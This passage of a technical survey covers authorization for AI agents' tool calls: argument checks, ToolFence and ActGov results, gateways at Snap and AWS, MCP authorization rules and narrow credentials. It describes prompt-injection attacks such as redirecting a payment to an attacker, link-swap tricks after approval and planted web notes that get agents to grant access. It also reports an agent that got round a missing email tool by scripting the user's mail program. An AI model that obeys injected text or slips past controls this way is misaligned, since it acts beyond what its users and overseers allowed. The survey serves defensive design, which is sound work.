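        user    = session.user               # never from call.arguments
        rule    = rules[call.tool]           # unknown tool: error
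        issue   = tracker.look_up(call.arguments.issue_id)
        request = freeze(user, "read", issue.id, issue.project)
        if not rule.permits(request):
            return refuse(call)
    except any error:
        return refuse(call)
    return tracker.execute(request)          # not the original call
```

The user's identity comes from the login session, which the model cannot change. If the tool accepted an argument such as `on_behalf_of`, anyone whose text influenced the model could choose whom the agent acted for. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that also takes the call's destination from the tool's registration and its purpose from the active task, and ignores any claim of authority in the arguments.

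Next, the code looks up issue 4172, since the number alone doesn't identify the project, and finds that it belongs to payroll. It then puts the request in its final form, with the user, action, issue and project filled in, so that no later step has to interpret anything. The rule permits a read only if the user belongs to the issue's project. This user doesn't belong to payroll, so the code refuses the read.

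The code also refuses the call when it meets a case nobody planned for, including an error in the check itself. This is easy to get wrong. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) presents ScopeGate, a checker that sets a ceiling on payments. An early prototype let through an amount of NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that refuses only amounts greater than the ceiling lets it pass. The corrected version allows an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

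The Agentao harness, which *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes as conservative, has a different default. It refuses unknown tools and malformed calls, then works through several layers of rules. If no rule matches and the tool isn't marked as needing confirmation, the harness allows the call. A developer who registers a new tool and forgets both the rule and the mark could therefore let the model use it without confirmation.

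If the rule permits the request, the tracker receives the frozen request rather than the model's original call, because the check and the tracker might otherwise interpret the same text differently.

The refusal should be identical whether issue 4172 is off limits or doesn't exist. Otherwise, someone could find out which issues exist in the payroll project by trying numbers. Quarkslab's repaired tool does this by comparing the two patient numbers before it queries the database. The full reason can go into a log. In one test, Mellafe Zuvic gave an attacking model ScopeGate's reasons for refusal over 40 rounds, and all 29 of its unauthorized attempts still failed. Detailed errors may do little harm when the rule is exact, though the test used only one attacker with a small budget.

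The check would still let the database password into the context, because the engineer may read the issue that contains it.

### From a name to an object

The lookup step is easy to get wrong because a call contains names, while the rules apply to the objects those names refer to. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many exploits against coding agents to this mismatch. A rule might protect `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. If `config.txt` is a link to `.env`, a check that compares only file names will let the agent read the passwords. In one disclosed case, six coding assistants asked for approval to edit what looked like an ordinary project file but was a link, so the edit changed a file in the user's home directory that the approval request had not named. Commey's system follows the link first, so a reviewer sees a request to read `.env`.

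In business software, someone usually has to write the mapping from calls to permissions by hand. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application supplies a function that takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. For example, a request for calendar events from January 1 to January 31 needs permission to read January. If the function returns only that permission for a call that reads until the middle of February, AC4A enforces the wrong requirement and cannot detect the mistake.

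The paper's sample calendar function infers the type of action from words in the endpoint's name, such as "create" or "update", and treats anything else as a read. It would therefore misclassify an endpoint called `delete_event` as a read. Sharma and Grossman suggest that endpoints nobody has mapped should require broad permissions, which is safer because most agents could not use them.

A correct mapping can also become wrong if the tool's behavior changes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. A check written for the old version would keep approving calls that now disclose data.

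### Changes between the check and the action

Somebody could move an issue from payments to payroll just after the check approves a read. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the pseudocode, the frozen request includes the project, so the tracker can return the issue only if it is still in payments when the read runs.

Human approvals make the gap between checking a call and executing it much longer. While building the system, Commey found that an agent could ask to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate, and wait for approval. It could then point the link at `.env` and use the approval to read the passwords. The system had tied the approval to the text of the request, which hadn't changed. The fix ties the approval to the file itself and makes it valid only once. *The Claws in Plain Sight* describes a monitor that ties each confirmation to a hash, or digital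 fingerprint, of the complete call, so that changing any argument cancels the confirmation. A hash of the call alone would not have caught the altered link, because the call itself stayed the same.

An agent also creates a gap whenever it reads something in one call and relies on it in the next, because the thing it read may change in between. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the 66 AgentDojo user tasks that require at least two tool calls and judged 56 of them potentially vulnerable to such a change. The model's processing time left an average gap of 1.77 seconds. Combining the two calls into a single tool reduced the gap to 0.08 seconds, which is still long enough for another program to act. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage plans with this gap reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.

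Limits on spending or quantity have the same weakness. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes one purchase and an agent that delegates it to two other agents. If each may buy one item, together they can buy two without either breaking its own limit. The system has to check the shared limit and reserve the item in one indivisible step. If the request then times out, the purchase may still have happened, so the reservation has to stay until the seller's system confirms the outcome. Ordinary software handles retries by giving every attempt the same identifier, which lets the seller recognize a duplicate. An agent may instead retry by changing the arguments, splitting the order or switching to another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

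### In the harness or in the tool

The same check can run in the harness or in the tool's own code.

| | Check in the harness | Check in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who maintains it | The team that runs the agent | The team that owns the tool |
| What it covers | All the tools that one agent calls through the harness | All the agents that call that tool |
| Another client calls the same tool | No check, unless that client has its own | The same check |
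| Knowledge of the task and earlier calls | Direct | Only what the harness sends |

Agentao's harness uses one decision procedure for built-in tools, tools from MCP servers and calls by sub-agents, so a team can write its restrictions once. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that after the harness authorizes a request, it cannot guarantee how an outside service behaves.

A check in the tool applies even to callers that the tool's developers may not know about. If Quarkslab had put its comparison in the chat program, a second program using the same tool could still have fetched any patient's history. However, a tool on a remote server depends on the harness to send it the user's identity and request. Without the request, the tracker's `read_issue` tool could check that the engineer belongs to payments, but not that she asked only about open issues.

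Most organizations will want checks in both the tool and the harness, with the tool enforcing who may access which object and the harness enforcing limits that depend on the task. The documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) describes both. Inside a tool, developers can, for instance, set a context that limits queries to particular tables. Callbacks and plugins in the harness can check a call's parameters before or after it runs.

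Neither check is likely to exist unless someone adds it. Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of three popular toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools or actions an agent has, but none checked the argument values in each call against an authorization policy by default. Stripe's toolkit accepts a list of allowed actions and a key with restricted permissions, then forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplies. In a mock shop that Mellafe Zuvic built on LangChain, a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's ran normally. The same call failed once ScopeGate compared the account with a list of verified ones.

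### Why a tool's name is too coarse

Allowing a tool by name does not restrict its arguments. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates this with `send_money(recipient, amount)`. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and injected text leads the agent to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead. Both calls have the right amount and a valid recipient, and both use the tool the task requires, so a list of allowed tools would approve either one.

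ToolFence limits where each argument may come from. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate language model drafts a list of capabilities from the user's request and a trusted description of the tools. Each capability specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and one of three conditions for every parameter.

Some parameters are fixed by the task, so their values must match ones in the user's request or in a trusted record. Others are derived, so their values must appear in the output of a particular tool call made in the same session. For example, if the user says to pay whoever is named in a certain bill, the recipient must come from reading that bill, and the payment fails if the agent hasn't read it yet. The remaining parameters are free, and the agent may choose them because they don't affect who receives what. The wording of a payment note might be one.

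Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the list. If the tool and values match an entry that has uses left, the code reserves one use and lets the call go ahead. In the example, Mallory doesn't match BillPay, so the payment fails.

The first draft will sometimes omit a legitimate step, such as searching a drive for the file to attach. ToolFence then has another model decide whether to add the missing capability. This reviewer sees the user's request and the kinds of arguments involved, but not their values. If it approves, the agent must propose the call again, and the code checks the values as usual, including whether the recipient is the right one. Models therefore still help decide what kinds of action are allowed.

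Checking that a value was derived from the source the user named doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit that source. For example, if an attacker puts their own account number on a bill the user asked to pay, the number still comes from that bill, so the check passes.

### How ToolFence performed

To test the argument checks, Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 629 pairs of user task and attack by the tools each needs. In 524 pairs, the attack requires at least one tool that the user's task does not. In 85, the attack uses only tools the user's task needs but changes an argument such as the recipient or file path. Half of these are in the banking setting. The other 20 pairs, mostly attacks that try to stop the agent from working, fit neither group.

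Li and colleagues ran six styles of injection against four models. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the models. A defense that only restricts which tools the model can call did noticeably worse on attacks that reuse a tool the task needs. They also used three other benchmarks, and the table shows the results for Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed without attack, no defense | Tasks completed without attack, ToolFence |
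|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: injected tool output | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench: injected tool output and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The best evidence for checking arguments comes from testing ToolFence without those checks. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, removing them raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0% and hardly changed how many user tasks the agent completed under attack. Removing the reviewer instead left attack success about the same but lowered task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defense.

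In a separate test, Li and colleagues replayed 285 unauthorized proposals against increasingly detailed permissions. Permissions based on tool name alone let 89% of them through. Also restricting the source of each argument reduced this to 81%. Restricting the stage of the task as well brought it down to 41%, and adding a limit on uses brought it below 2%. The team had added many proposals that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier call, so these figures don't show how much each restriction would matter in practice.

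The last five proposals came from a single task, in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the number's origin could not help because it came from the user.

AgentLAB's high rate has a different cause. Its attacks scatter instructions across several records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewer may then approve too broad a permission. The attackers wrote these texts against another model and did not adapt them to ToolFence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

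### ActGov and what a model still judges

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) also checks every call before it runs, but it first fills in a standard set of facts about the call. Code supplies many of them, such as whether the task permits this tool and whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A language model supplies those that require understanding text, such as where an argument came from, by choosing from a short list of answers. Code then applies the rules to the completed record. One rule might forbid sending anything out on the basis of untrusted content, and another might impose a further condition when an argument's origin is unclear.

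This restricts the model to small factual questions, but a wrong answer can still decide the outcome. If the model labels an attacker's account number as coming from the user, the code will apply the correct rule to false information. ToolFence avoids this risk by comparing the values themselves. But an exact comparison may reject a legitimate value that the agent has rewritten, such as a date in another format.

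Zhang and colleagues used half of the attack cases in AgentDojo and in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks, to develop the rules. A model drafted the rules and people reviewed them. On the other half of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with any of the four models tested, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% without a defense. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without one.

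The rules also blocked legitimate work. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by about 12 percentage points, from 87.8% to 75.5%. Without the rules, the attacks they were meant to prevent had succeeded in 6.1% of cases. That trade-off may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries.

The rules worked badly outside the benchmark used to develop them. Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, still with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Refusing by default prevented any attack from succeeding, but it also limited the agent to completing 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under AgentDyn's own rules. A company that adds tools or changes how it works should expect to revise its rules each time.

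### Tools that cover too many actions

All of these checks depend on a call's arguments showing what the call will do. This is true of `read_issue`, which performs one action on one object. But a shell command can do nearly anything that the agent's account on the computer permits. Commey points out that a general interpreter takes a whole program as its argument, so no check on the argument can make it safe. Lists of approved commands have a similar problem, because even a command meant for viewing files may have options that write files or start other programs.

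Commey tested several designs with 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker already had complete control of the agent. A list of approved tools and commands failed against 66 of them. Adding the kind of sandbox that coding agents commonly use reduced that to 56. Commey's own design works out which file, program or address each request refers to, and it sandboxes any program the agent starts under the same file rules. It held 14 attacks for human review and failed against two. Both sent an access key to an approved address, one in encoded form and the other split across two requests. The design completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defense, so other attackers may find gaps that the test did not cover.

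A developer can often avoid the problem by offering several narrow tools instead of a shell. Coding agents usually need to run programs, so their firm limits have to come from the operating system and the account's permissions. The administrator of the example agent can leave out the shell because the agent only has to summarize a list of issues.

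## Gateways between agents and tools

A company with one agent can put its checks in that agent's harness. If the example company adds a coding agent and a support agent, each with its own harness, it has to write the project rule into each one and keep the copies consistent. A gateway lets the company keep the rule in one place, since all three agents send their calls through it.

### What a gateway does with a call

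Suppose the engineer's agent proposes `read_issue(issue_id: 4172)` and the harness sends the call to the gateway. The gateway first identifies the agent and the engineer it is working for. It should take both identities from tokens, never from the call's arguments.

The gateway then finds the tool. It usually combines tools from many servers into one list, and two of them may both be called `search`. If the gateway confuses them, it will apply one tool's rule to calls for the other. Model Context Protocol suggests putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name. It warns against using the name a server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same name.

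Next, the gateway sends a description of the request to a decision service, which allows or denies it. If the request is allowed, the gateway forwards the call with a credential that the tracker accepts. The agent never has to hold the tracker's token, so it can't use that token to bypass the check. Either way, the gateway records who requested what and whether the call went ahead.

### Separating enforcement from the decision

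In this example, the gateway is the enforcement point, and the decision service is what security engineers call a policy decision point. Separating the two lets a gateway, a tool and an ordinary website use the same rules, and an administrator can change a rule without modifying any of them.

The enforcement point, such as a gateway, and the service that makes authorization decisions need a common way to exchange requests and responses. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity, approved a standard for this in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). It is often called AuthZEN, after the working group that wrote it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a request as having a subject (the user or machine), an action, a resource and, optionally,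 a context such as the time of day. The response contains a `decision` that is either true or false. If it is false, the enforcement point must block the request. The response can also include a reason or a request for a stronger login.

Each evaluation has one subject, but an agent's call involves at least two parties. A gateway can check both by putting two evaluations in one message:

```
{
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
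  "resource": { "type": "issue", "id": "4172",
                "properties": { "project": "payroll" } },
  "evaluations": [
    { "subject": { "type": "user",  "id": "engineer@example.com" } },
    { "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "issue-summarizer" } }
  ],
  "options": { "evaluations_semantic": "deny_on_first_deny" }
}
```

Both evaluations share the action and resource at the top. The last line makes the decision service stop at the first refusal. Here it stops after refusing the engineer, who doesn't belong to payroll.

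The request includes the issue's project because many decision services store no data of their own, so the enforcement point has to supply such facts.

Gazitt and colleagues standardize only this exchange. They leave the rule language and the design of the decision service to whoever builds the service, so a company can follow the standard exactly and still have bad rules.

### Snap's gateway

Two identity failures shaped the gateway that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, built for its employees and their agents. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes an MCP server that worked on an engineer's machine but failed once Snap connected it to a central gateway. The receiving service's logs now listed the caller as the MCP server's service account (an identity for a program) instead of the engineer. In another test, an agent on a remote machine opened a pull request (a proposed code change) for an engineer,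 but GitHub listed the agent's app as the author.

Snap's internal services authenticated each other one step at a time. If service A calls B and B calls C, then C can confirm that B called it but has no information about A. In one failure, the call didn't work, so the problem was at least obvious. In the other, the call succeeded but the record named the wrong party, which is worse for anyone who later investigates a bad change.

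Snap now uses an Agent Attestation Token, which names both the original requester and the agent making the call. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, and they must first establish who that person is. For a request made in Slack, Snap verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before creating the token. The model doesn't supply the name, so a prompt injection should not be able to change whose request it appears to be, though it could still misuse that person's access.

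At Snap, when an agent acts for a person, the gateway allows a call to a restricted tool only if both the agent and the person may use it. A person outside a team therefore cannot use an agent to reach a tool restricted to that team, and an agent acting for someone with broader access can still use only the tools Snap has granted it. Agents start with read-only permissions, and both the agent's team and the tool's owner must approve a grant for a destructive tool.

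In the invented example, this rule would stop the engineer from reading payroll issues through the agent. Like the call-site check, it would still let the database password into the context. The rule also gives less protection when the user has broad access. If a finance director uses an agent with many grants, an attacker who injects an instruction has many permissions to exploit.

The gateway serves more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, 2026, people and Casper, Snap's own agent, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it. Automated programs running under service accounts make several million more calls a week. These calls involve no person whose permissions could be checked, so the rule of checking both parties covers only a minority of the traffic. The figures show that a gateway can handle this many calls, but they don't measure how well it stops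 attacks.

Snap first gave employees a proxy that ran on their own machines, with most MCP servers in local containers. This became hard to manage once there were more than about ten servers. Docker, which was developing a gateway product, built the core of the central, hosted version that followed. In the summer of 2026, a data team created a new MCP server and had it running on the gateway within a week. Casper could then use it without separate integration work.

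Snap considered storing users' logins for outside services in the gateway but put them in an existing token service that its security team runs. When an MCP server calls an outside service such as Jira, the token service adds the user's credential, so the call is made under the user's own account.

Cloudflare is taking a similar approach with *WriteGuard*, where each call carries both the person's identity and the agent's, and each tool has a risk level. Adding a comment is a "contained write", while merging code or deleting records in bulk is "critical".

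### AWS's gateway policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes the gateway as the enforcement point and a separate product, Policy, as the rules engine.

Administrators write permit and forbid rules in Cedar, a typed policy language. The gateway evaluates them before every call and refuses any call that no rule permits. A forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Rules can refer to the tool's arguments, facts in the user's login token, and conditions such as the time of day. In AWS's example, clinicians may reschedule appointments only for patients assigned to them.

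This is much more detailed than a list of allowed tools, but the gateway still needs a list of the patients in the panel. If it reads that list from the login token, a patient who moves to another clinician at noon may still appear in a token from that morning. A query to the clinic's database would be more up to date, but would make the gateway depend on another system.

AWS recommends running new policies in a log-only mode first, in which the gateway records the calls it would have refused but lets them through. This helps administrators find rules that would block ordinary work, as the rules in ActGov did. The new policies provide no protection until the team switches to enforcement.

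Each target has exactly one authentication configuration for the connection to the tool, which is an AWS role, an API key or an OAuth client credential, depending on the type of target. (OAuth is a common standard for granting software limited access to an account.) These identify an application or a role, so the tool may be unable to distinguish the engineer from the finance director unless the call also carries the user's identity. AWS warns against letting every call run with the agent's permissions. Snap's design does more here, because the outside service receives the user's own credential and can apply its own rules about that user.

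AWS also recommends a human approval step for tools that change things. The workflow pauses the call, sends a request to a reviewer and resumes only after the reviewer answers. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to someone else.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A gateway that leaves a tool out of the model's list must still refuse calls to it, just as a tool server must. The model might find the tool's name in a project file or injected text, or guess that a server with `read_issue` also has `update_issue`. Another program can also send the call.

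*Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes a restriction that is stronger than hiding a tool from the model but covers only one route to the server. Gomez, a developer, built a demonstration with three agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and one MCP server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four of the tools, the finance agent two and the inventory agent the other two. The orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, enforced these limits whatever the model proposed. But Gomez found no corresponding check in the server's code, which had no authentication at all. Any program that could reach the server's address directly could therefore look up inventory, which the orchestrator prevented the finance agent from doing.

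The server needs its own check, or it must accept calls only from a gateway that has one. Leaving the tool out of the list is still worthwhile because it shortens the context and, as AWS points out, an agent that sees hundreds of tools is more likely to choose the wrong one. AWS's gateway therefore offers a search tool that lets an agent find tools by description without seeing them all. The policy check must still run on whichever tool the agent picks.

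### What the MCP specification requires

Gomez's server would not necessarily break MCP's authorization rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional. A server that supports authorization and communicates over HTTP, the web's standard protocol, should follow the specification. A server that runs as a local process should instead take its credentials from its environment. The rules for tools are harder to reconcile with an open server, because they require every server to implement "proper access controls", though they don't specify what those are.

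When an MCP server uses authorization, it rejects a client's first call without a token and returns a 401 error that directs the client to an authorization server. The user logs in there and approves access, and the authorization server issues a token. The client must include the token in every later request, and the MCP server must check that the token was meant for that server.

A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should return a 403 error that lists the missing scopes, and the client can request a new token that includes them. The client should request its earlier scopes too, so that it keeps access it still needs. Over a long session, an agent can therefore build up more authority than its current step requires.

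| Matter | What the specification requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of authorization | Nothing | Whether a server has it |
| Tokens | The server accepts only tokens meant for it | How the authorization server decides whom to approve |
| Scopes | The server takes broader and narrower scopes into account | Which scopes exist and which tools or records they cover |
| Calls to a backend | The server uses a separate token | How it obtains one on the user's behalf |
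| Human approval | Nothing, though it recommends letting a person refuse calls | Which calls need approval |

The rule about separate tokens matters most for gateways. A gateway that receives MCP calls from agents is itself an MCP server, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass the client's token to another service. If servers accepted each other's tokens, a token for a harmless service could give access to a sensitive one. But the ban doesn't specify how the gateway should access the tracker on the engineer's behalf. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), written two months before the current version of the specification, says every enterprise integration was improvising a way to do this. Token exchange, in which a service trades one token for another, is a common solution, but the core specification still doesn't prescribe it.

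The next two versions of MCP have target dates of March 30 and September 28, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol.

### Calls that take another route

A gateway has no effect on calls that bypass it. *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (Ben Greenberg, 2026) retells a story from Michael Forrester of Accenture about an employee who wanted an agent to send email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through the employee's own mail program. There was no attacker, and the agent used only software already on an approved machine. An agent that can run programs or use a signed-in browser may have several such routes around the gateway.

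One way to keep an agent from bypassing the gateway is to limit egress, meaning the outside addresses its machine can reach. If a firewall allows connections only to the gateway, the agent has to use it. This works well for an agent on its own server but less well on an employee's laptop, where the mail program and browser also need the network. Even a short list of approved addresses doesn't control what the agent sends to them, and both attacks that succeeded against Commey's design used an approved address.

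The other option is to have the backend refuse the action, since every route to it ends there. Greenberg recommends this for email, but whether it works depends on whose identity the mail service receives. In Forrester's story, the agent's message looked like an employee sending mail from their own account, which is normally fine. The service could refuse the agent and still serve the employee only if the agent had its own identity. The backend can also block an action for everyone, such as emailing customer lists to outside addresses.

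### Resources and prompts

Besides tools, MCP servers can offer resources, such as files that a client reads by address, and prompts, which are prepared pieces of text. A client requests these through separate methods, `resources/read` and `prompts/get`. A gateway whose rules cover only `tools/call` may block a tool that reads a configuration file but let the agent fetch the same file as a resource. Checking the server's list of resources isn't enough to find these cases, because a tool can return a link to a resource that isn't on the list.

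The current version makes this gap easier to close. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to put the method in a header on every request. Requests to call a tool, get a prompt or read a resource must also give the tool's name, the prompt's name or the resource's address in a header. A gateway can therefore apply rules to all three and refuse any method for which it has no rule. MCP servers that run as local processes don't communicate over HTTP, so these headers don't help with them.

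### What the arguments do not show

The code at the call site had to look up issue 4172 in the tracker to determine that it belongs to payroll. A gateway could do the same, but one that serves 60 servers would need a lookup for each kind of record and would have to keep up with changes in all of them. Some arguments are even harder to check, such as the database query that `execute_sql`, an example tool in MCP's documentation, takes as text. To determine which records the query would return, the gateway would have to interpret it using the layout of the database.

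A gateway that reads only headers has even less detail, because clients can copy only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values into headers, and nothing inside a list. A gateway has to read the request body to check an email's recipients, which are often a list, or a payment amount, which may include cents.

For this reason the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, advises that the server compare a record's owner with the caller's identity on every call. AuthZed's *mcp authorization patterns* argues that gateways fall short for agents because they cannot work out permissions for unpredictable chains of reads and writes. AuthZed sells authorization software, and its criticism fits gateways that only match a user's role to a network address. Snap's gateway does more by checking both the person and the agent, and AWS's can check arguments. But a gateway that treats each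 call separately will still miss an agent that leaks data through a permitted read followed by a permitted email.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

A gateway can approve one call while the server executes another if the request's header and body name different tools. For example, if the header names `list_issues` but the body names `update_issue`, a gateway that reads the header can approve the request under its rule for listing, and a server that acts on the body will run the update. Model Context Protocol requires servers that read the body to compare the two names and reject a mismatch. Older versions of the protocol don't have this rule, so a gateway that decides from headers should check the protocol version and refuse requests that use those versions. It also has to decode names before comparing them with its rules, because clients must encode names that contain unusual characters.

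A gateway can also become a confused deputy. If it connects to an outside service using one fixed client ID for all its users' agents, the service sees the same application each time and cannot tell which agent the user meant to approve. An attacker could exploit this to obtain a token without the user's consent. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such a gateway to ask the user to approve each client that registers with it automatically, before sending the user on to the outside service.

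Many gateways hold credentials for many backends, so a break-in at the gateway could expose all of them. Storing the credentials in another service, as Snap does for outside services, makes them harder to copy, but someone who controlled the gateway might still be able to send calls that use them. The tracker's own rules can still block some of those calls, but only if the gateway's account has limited permissions. If that account can read all forty projects, the tracker will let the gateway read any of them.

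The gateway or its decision service will sometimes stop working. A gateway that fails closed refuses calls when it can't get a decision. Gazitt and colleagues count an individual evaluation that produces an error as a refusal. But if the whole request fails, for instance because the decision service is down, the gateway receives an error instead of a decision, and its own code must treat that error as a refusal.

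A gateway that fails closed blocks every call while it is down. At Snap, where people and Casper make about 9,500 calls an hour on average, an hour's outage would stop them all. Letting calls through during an outage could let an attacker make calls the gateway would have refused, and reusing old decisions can let a former employee keep access. A company might reasonably reuse decisions for a minute or two on harmless reads and refuse everything else.

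### Gateway and call-site checks compared

| | Gateway | Check at the call site |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the agents and tools that connect through it | One agent's calls if the check is in the harness; all callers of one tool if it is in the tool |
| Detail | User, agent, tool and arguments; records only with an extra lookup | Also the task in the harness, or the particular record in the tool |
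| Upkeep | One place for rules, but someone must keep entries for every tool | Separate code in each harness or tool, which can drift apart |
| Single point of failure | Yes; an outage or error can affect every agent | No; a fault usually affects one agent or tool |

Grants still need upkeep behind a gateway, so the difference in upkeep is smaller than it might seem. Snap's gateway keeps its grants in one place, but they cover over 1,100 tools, and the owners of those tools have to help decide who gets them. A gateway mostly saves the work of rebuilding login, logging and policy checks for every agent. It also lets a security team withdraw an agent's access to a tool everywhere at once, which is slow when the team has to change the rule in a dozen programs.

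For a company with one agent and two tools, a gateway probably isn't worth adding, because a check in the tool covers the same calls with fewer parts that can fail. The invented company would benefit from one once several teams ran agents against the tracker. It could then use the gateway to confirm who is calling, limit each agent to its tools and keep the log. The tracker's tool code should still check that the engineer belongs to the issue's project, since it can look that up directly and its check also covers calls that bypass the gateway.

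## Limiting the credentials an agent holds

A harness or gateway can block only the calls that pass through it. The backend enforces a credential's limits, so they apply whichever route a call takes. If the example agent's token covered only the payments project, the tracker would not return a payroll issue, even to a script the agent had written to bypass the gateway.

### Valid but too broad

The example agent's token is valid, but it gives access to thirty-nine projects that the task doesn't involve. According to Microsoft (2026), this usually happens because teams grant broader access than they intended instead of rethinking the role, and they rarely review it afterward. Even when its access to each system seems modest, an agent that can reach email, files, tickets and code can combine their data in ways nobody approved.

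An agent often inherits its permissions from a person, without anyone choosing them. An agent working in a signed-in browser can do whatever that person can do there. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents on two production models by planting a two-sentence note on a web page. In all 73 attack runs without a defense, the agent approved an access grant or registered a webhook (an address to which a service automatically sends data) that the task did not name. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorize a grant, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. When the service enforced the same rule, none of 70 succeeded, although the agent sent the request every time.

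Coding agents that run under a person's account can also access that person's secrets. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested agents by asking them to read a secret, such as an API key, from another process belonging to the same user. Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. Sub-agents also inherited authority.

When an agent inherits a service's access, everyone who uses the agent can access whatever that service can. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, therefore decides for each server whose authority a call should carry. The document server receives a token for the employee and returns only what that employee may read. A database with a fixed set of tables accepts the agent's own identity. The agent never holds a token for email. It proposes a message, and after an employee approves it,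 the application's backend sends it with a token obtained from that employee's login.

A credential's effect is hard to measure because a model may propose different calls each time it runs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the same request under different credentials. Five small models, running locally, read injected text during tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The test then submitted each model's next request, unchanged, under a broad token and three narrower arrangements. Of the 2,054 actions the models chose outside their tasks, 1,649 ran with the broad token and none ran with the narrower credentials. With the narrower credentials, the service still accepted every request that the task permitted.

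The injections misled the models just as often when the agent's credentials were limited, but the service refused the resulting calls. Hagverdiyev wrote the correct permissions by hand for all 128 scenarios, so the result shows what well-chosen permissions can block, but not how a company would choose them.

### The intersection rule

Several designs calculate an agent's permissions as an intersection, which means that an action must be on every party's list. The demonstration in Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) intersects the user's permissions with the agent's, much as Snap's gateway does. Zhou and Zhang add the task, whose grant is a part of the user's authority that organizational policy can restrict further. With the data owner's policy included, the rule is:

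```
effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights
                       ∩ task's scope ∩ data owner's policy
```

Suppose the team that owns the tracker has decided that agents must not read issues marked confidential. The engineer's request then proceeds as follows.

| Source of the limit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Engineer's rights | Read and update issues in payments |
| Agent's rights | Read issues in all forty projects |
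| Task's scope | List and read open issues in payments |
| Data owner's policy | Read any issue not marked confidential |
| All four together | List and read open payments issues not marked confidential |

This engineer's own rights already exclude payroll. If a finance director with access to all forty projects asked for the same summary, the director's and agent's rights together would still allow access to all forty, and only the task's scope would limit the agent to payments. Limiting access by task therefore matters most for the users whose accounts are most worth attacking.

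Limiting an agent to the permissions that the user and the application share doesn't stop it from reading a database password in an issue unless somebody has marked that issue confidential. The limit can also apply to how many times the agent may do something. In *Agenra* (2026), the user's permissions and the application's have separate counters, so if the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the second email fails.

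The rule assumes one user. An agent in a shared channel may answer Alice, who can see revenue data, and then Bob, who can't. Limiting the agent to the permissions they share would be safe but make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, doubts that anyone can yet build access control for this case from end to end.

### Putting the limits into a token

Developers usually express such limits as OAuth scopes. The tracker might define `issues:read` and `issues:write`, and the agent would request only `issues:read`. But that scope specifies an operation, not which issues it applies to. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that this problem is structural, because tasks imply particular values, some of which don't exist yet when the token is issued. For instance, no scope can encode "a quarter of my Citi balance" in advance.

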